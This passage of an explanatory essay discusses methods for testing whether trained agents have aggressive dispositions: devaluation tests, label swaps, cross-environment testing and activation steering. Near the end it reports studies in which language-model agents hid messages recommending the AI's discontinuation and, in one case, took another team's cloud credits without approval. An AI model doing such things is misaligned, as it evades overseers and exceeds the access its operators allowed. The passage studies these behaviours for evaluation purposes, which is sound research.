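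If the agent does stop firing, this doesn't prove that it plans ahead. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes another mechanism that can pass the test, in which an agent stores what tends to follow from its actions separately from what those outcomes are worth. In a simplified form, the value of action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_o M(s,a,o)\,w(o),$$

where $M$ is the discounted amount of outcome $o$ that the agent expects and $w$ is its current worth. If firing leads to two extra apples, and apples fall in worth from 1 to 0, the value of firing falls from 2 to 0 without any simulation of the future. Either way, stopping would suggest that the agent had fired to get apples, which counts against a motive to harm.

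Researchers could separate a habit of firing the beam from a motive to remove the rival by running two tests. They could make the apples worthless in one and the beam harmless in the other, giving the agent a chance to learn that the beam is harmless. An agent that fires out of habit should keep firing in both tests. An agent that tags its rival only to get apples should stop in both. An agent with a motive to remove its rival should keep firing when the apples are worthless and stop when the beam is harmless.

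A language model is easier to test because the experimenter can tell it that an outcome is now worthless. Schulz and Scheuber propose this for agents that have learned from rewards, and suggest comparing two copies of the same agent, one trained briefly and the other for a long time. But language models can also show something like habit. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a model can get stuck repeating the same output, so persistence alone can't show that it is acting deliberately.

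### A new weapon, a new game and a price

Researchers can replace the beam only if the agent has another way to hinder its rival. With Gathering's existing network, they could disable the beam and record how often the agent gets between its rival and the apples. They could also give the agent a new action, such as a button that locks the rival out, and train it alongside a comparison policy. If the agent with a history of tagging learned to use the button sooner, something from that history would have carried over to the new action.

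An agent that learns unusually fast to press a button that harms its rival might only be skilled at tracking the rival. A useful control would be a second button that helps the rival but requires the same tracking. If the agent learned to use both buttons unusually fast, it would have carried over a skill from earlier training. Unusually fast learning with only the harmful button would be better evidence of a tendency to attack.

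Changing how a game looks can reverse conclusions about a player. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four open language models play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. When asked only for an action, the three larger models cooperated in every round. When the game was disguised and the actions were renamed "Circle" and "Square", their cooperation fell to 36 to 52 per cent. In six new social dilemmas with the same neutral labels, they cooperated 0 to 39 per cent of the time.

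The models' apparent cooperativeness depended on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". Apparent aggression could also depend on labels, as it did for the selfish model that kept choosing "action2" after Tennant and colleagues swapped the actions' meanings. A test of generality should therefore change the labels and the payoffs separately. In a grid world, one version could change the other player's colour, and another could make the beam help that player.

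Subtracting points for each attack would measure how much reward an agent gives up to attack. In the earlier invented example, removing a rival for 25 steps gained 0.75 apples when the patch yielded 0.1 apples per step. An agent that attacks only for apples should then stop when the penalty for a tag exceeds 0.75 points. An agent that had learned the penalty and still attacked when it was one point would be getting something else from the attack or making a mistake.

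An agent has to learn that firing now carries a penalty, and continued training can erase the tendency that researchers want to measure. Each penalized shot lowers the network's estimate of the value of firing, so the agent may eventually stop firing regardless of why it started. It would be more informative to compare how long policies with different training histories keep attacking.

### Separating training from the present situation

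Policies that trained in different worlds also meet different conditions whenever researchers test them where they trained. To separate the two influences, researchers can test every policy in every world with its weights fixed. The rates below are invented. They show the share of steps on which a policy fires after training under scarcity or plenty:

| What drives the firing | Scarcity-trained, tested in scarcity | Scarcity-trained, tested in plenty | Plenty-trained, tested in scarcity | Plenty-trained, tested in plenty |
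|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training history | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Present situation | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| A mixture | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Scarcity in both training and test | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If training history explains everything, each policy keeps its rate when it moves. If only the present situation matters, both policies fire on 30 per cent of steps in scarcity and 5 per cent in plenty. In the mixture, the effect of training is the difference between the two policies' average rates:

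$$\frac{0.30+0.20}{2}-\frac{0.15+0.05}{2}=0.15.$$

The effect of the present situation is the difference between the average rates in the two test worlds:

$$\frac{0.30+0.15}{2}-\frac{0.20+0.05}{2}=0.10.$$

The last row shows a context-bound tendency. The scarcity-trained policy fires often, but only in the conditions where it learned to. Averaging the rates would hide this, because training and the present situation would each show an effect of 0.125, so researchers should report all four rates.

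All four rows have the same first and last numbers, so an experimenter who tested policies only where they had trained would see 0.30 and 0.05 in every case and could not tell the explanations apart. The beam-use rates that Leibo and colleagues published have this limitation.

The pattern in the top row would show that training left a lasting difference in behaviour that current payoffs do not explain. It would not show a general tendency, because both test worlds use the same map, beam and rival. Researchers would still have to test whether the difference carries over to other kinds of situation, as with behavioural syndromes in animals.

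### How the results could mislead

A policy trained where apples are plentiful might rarely fire because it never learned to aim, just as small networks in Gathering may have fired less because attacking was hard to learn. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish an ability, what a machine can do when the situation calls for it, from a disposition, what it does when its abilities are intact. Researchers could train every policy both to pick apples and to hit harmless moving targets. A low attack rate would then be stronger evidence that a policy is peaceful.

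Tests can also look more varied than they are. Arghal and colleagues rotated and reflected their grids and swapped the start with the goal, and found no significant change in the model's performance. The model therefore probably did not rely on a particular layout, but every version was the same navigation task. Similarly, an agent that attacks on 50 rearranged maps may have learned only a narrow policy for one task.

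If a test drastically changes the game's appearance, an agent might stop attacking because its network no longer recognises anything on the screen. Researchers should check that the agent still picks apples competently before concluding that it has become peaceful.

Luck is another source of error, because training starts from random weights and involves random exploration. A thousand test games with one policy measure that policy precisely but are weak evidence of what the same training would usually produce. If scarcity has no effect and researchers train two policies in scarcity and two in plenty, the chance that both scarcity-trained policies fire more than both plenty-trained ones is 1 in 6. With three of each it is 1 in 20, and with five of each it is 1 in 252.

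The choice of prompts can have a similar effect. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos repeated their experiments with a fixed procedure for generating prompts and found that some details of their earlier results came from the particular sample they had used.

With language models, researchers also have to rule out that a model is continuing a familiar story. For states that training has produced, Schulz and Scheuber recommend a "told copy", which is a copy of the model from before the training that receives the training examples or a description of them in its prompt. If a model becomes hostile after being rewarded for beating rivals, and the told copy becomes equally hostile after only reading about those rewards, the experiment can't distinguish a learned tendency from the continuation of a story. Researchers must also check that the copy can use such a description, since a small model might ignore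 it.

### Varying the circumstances of language-model agents

Two studies from 2026 varied many features of a situation and measured how each feature affected the behaviour of language-model agents. Neither examined attacks on rivals, but researchers could use the same designs to study aggression.

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) studied "unsanctioned" behaviour, such as hiding a message that recommends discontinuing the AI. They built 11 environments and varied 12 factors independently. Six were "strategic", including threats to the AI, conflict between its goals and those of humans, and whether the unsanctioned act would work. The other six included the date, irrelevant background material and instructions about acting independently. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

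They estimated how much each factor changed the odds of unsanctioned behaviour. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 5 per cent to about 10 per cent, and a rate of 33 per cent to 50 per cent. They also gave each combination of model and environment its own baseline, so that a model that misbehaved often in every environment would not make a particular factor look important.

Strategic and non-strategic factors explained about equal shares of the behaviour. Some of the largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict with that goal, and telling it not to act in ways humans would disapprove of. Whether the unsanctioned act would achieve anything had only a small effect. Järviniemi and colleagues see this as some evidence that consequences did not strongly drive the behaviour, but note that the models may not have detected the difference, which was often subtler than the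 goal conflicts.

Järviniemi and colleagues' method also addresses a selection effect that could easily mislead researchers studying aggression. Suppose designers adjust a game with scarce apples until the agents fight, then add more apples and see less fighting. Scarcity may not have caused the fighting, because the designers selected a version in which fighting happened to be common, and almost any change might reduce it. Järviniemi and colleagues also had to adjust their environments, because the behaviour was rare at first, but they judged each adjustment on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models.

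In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven realistic computer tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, and came in eight versions. In most versions, the shortcut was against the rules. Each model ran every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. In one task, the model had to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall, and could take credits from another team without the required approval. Doing so comes close to taking over a scarce resource.

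The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. These comparisons, with 210 runs per version, show what made a difference:

| Change | Effect on the shortcut rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Blocking the official procedure | +15.7 |
| Permitting the shortcut | +6.2 |
| Making the rules vague | +4.8 |
| Making a permitted shortcut useless | −7.6 |
| Making the stakes critical | 0.0 |
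| Adding existential language to critical stakes | −0.5 |

In *Instrumental Choices*, making the shortcut more useful mattered more than raising the stakes. The models took it in 17 of 210 runs when it was permitted and useful, but in only 1 when it was permitted and useless. This is another form of the "useless but available" test, and the result fits the artifact view better than it fits a general urge to take resources or evade controls. Usefulness had only a small effect in *Propensity Inference*. The results may differ because agents in *Instrumental Choices* could use their tools to find out whether the shortcut would help.

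The policy mattered as well as the situation, as in the mixture row of the invented example. Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3 per cent of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. When the official route was blocked in the budget task, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, whereas GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

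Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that their results do not reveal the models' latent goals. Blocking the official route also made success depend on the ability to find and use the shortcut, so a model that rarely used it may have been less capable rather than more scrupulous.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also look inside a network for representations that guide its actions. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) did this for a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner.

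Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network tracked the position of the cheese. Changing one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage often sent the agent towards a different part of the maze, as if the cheese were there. But moving the real cheese redirected the agent more effectively than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had missed.

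Researchers could look for activity in a Gathering network that encodes the rival's position, then edit it to represent the rival somewhere else. If the agent fired at the new position, its shots would depend on where the network represents the rival, and not just on where apples grow. This would rule out some narrow habits, but it would not establish a motive, because any agent that aims well has to represent its target, whatever its reason for shooting.

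Persona vectors, a method from 2025, apply a similar idea to character traits in language models. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built one for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B. They prompted the model to answer moral dilemmas altruistically and selfishly, recorded its internal activity, and subtracted the average for selfish answers from the average for altruistic ones. They then added a multiple of the resulting vector $x$ to the model's activity $a$ while it played games:

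$$\tilde{a} = a + \beta x.$$

In the dictator game, where the model decides how much of \$100 to give away, the average gift rose from \$15 at $\beta = 0$ to \$55 at $\beta = 3$. The same vector also made the model more generous in two other games and more cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma. Sun and Zhang built the vector without using any of these games, so they had found something inside the model that could change its social behaviour across settings.

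Subtracting the vector had weaker and less predictable effects. Strong subtraction increased the amounts offered in two games, so selfishness may not simply be the opposite of altruism inside the model. A vector for forgiveness sometimes made the model sound more forgiving while its choices became less forgiving, so judging the model by its words alone would have led to the wrong conclusion.

Steering also doesn't show whether the unaltered model uses the same representation when it decides. Schulz and Scheuber point out that researchers usually compute such vectors from texts about a trait or from responses that display it. Adding a vector may therefore bring out a character the model learned from human writing. If adding a hostility vector made a model attack in every game, this would show that the model can be hostile, but not that competitive training made it hostile.

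Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found an internal direction in Llama-3-8B that controlled cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Setting the model's activity along this direction at a single layer could move the probability of cooperating from 0 to 0.925. In Stag Hunt, pushing the model in the same direction made it more likely to hunt hare, the safe choice that needs no partner. The researchers count this as partial transfer, but a direction that represented cooperation in general should have made the model more likely to hunt stag. Pushing the model in this direction had no clear effect in a third game.

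Repeating the search with new prompts consistently produced a different direction, almost at right angles to the original. Setting the model's activity along this new direction barely affected its choice. A researcher who had found only the new direction might have concluded that no single direction controlled cooperation.

Researchers would have better evidence of an aggressive motive if they found a representation in one game and the same representation passed tests in others. Its activity should track the rival's losses even when the agent gains nothing from them. Weakening it should reduce attacks with different weapons without impairing the agent's ability to aim or pick apples, and equally large changes in random directions should not have the same effect. If competitive training produced the motive, the representation should be weaker or absent in a copy of the agent that had the same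 amount of training without rivals.
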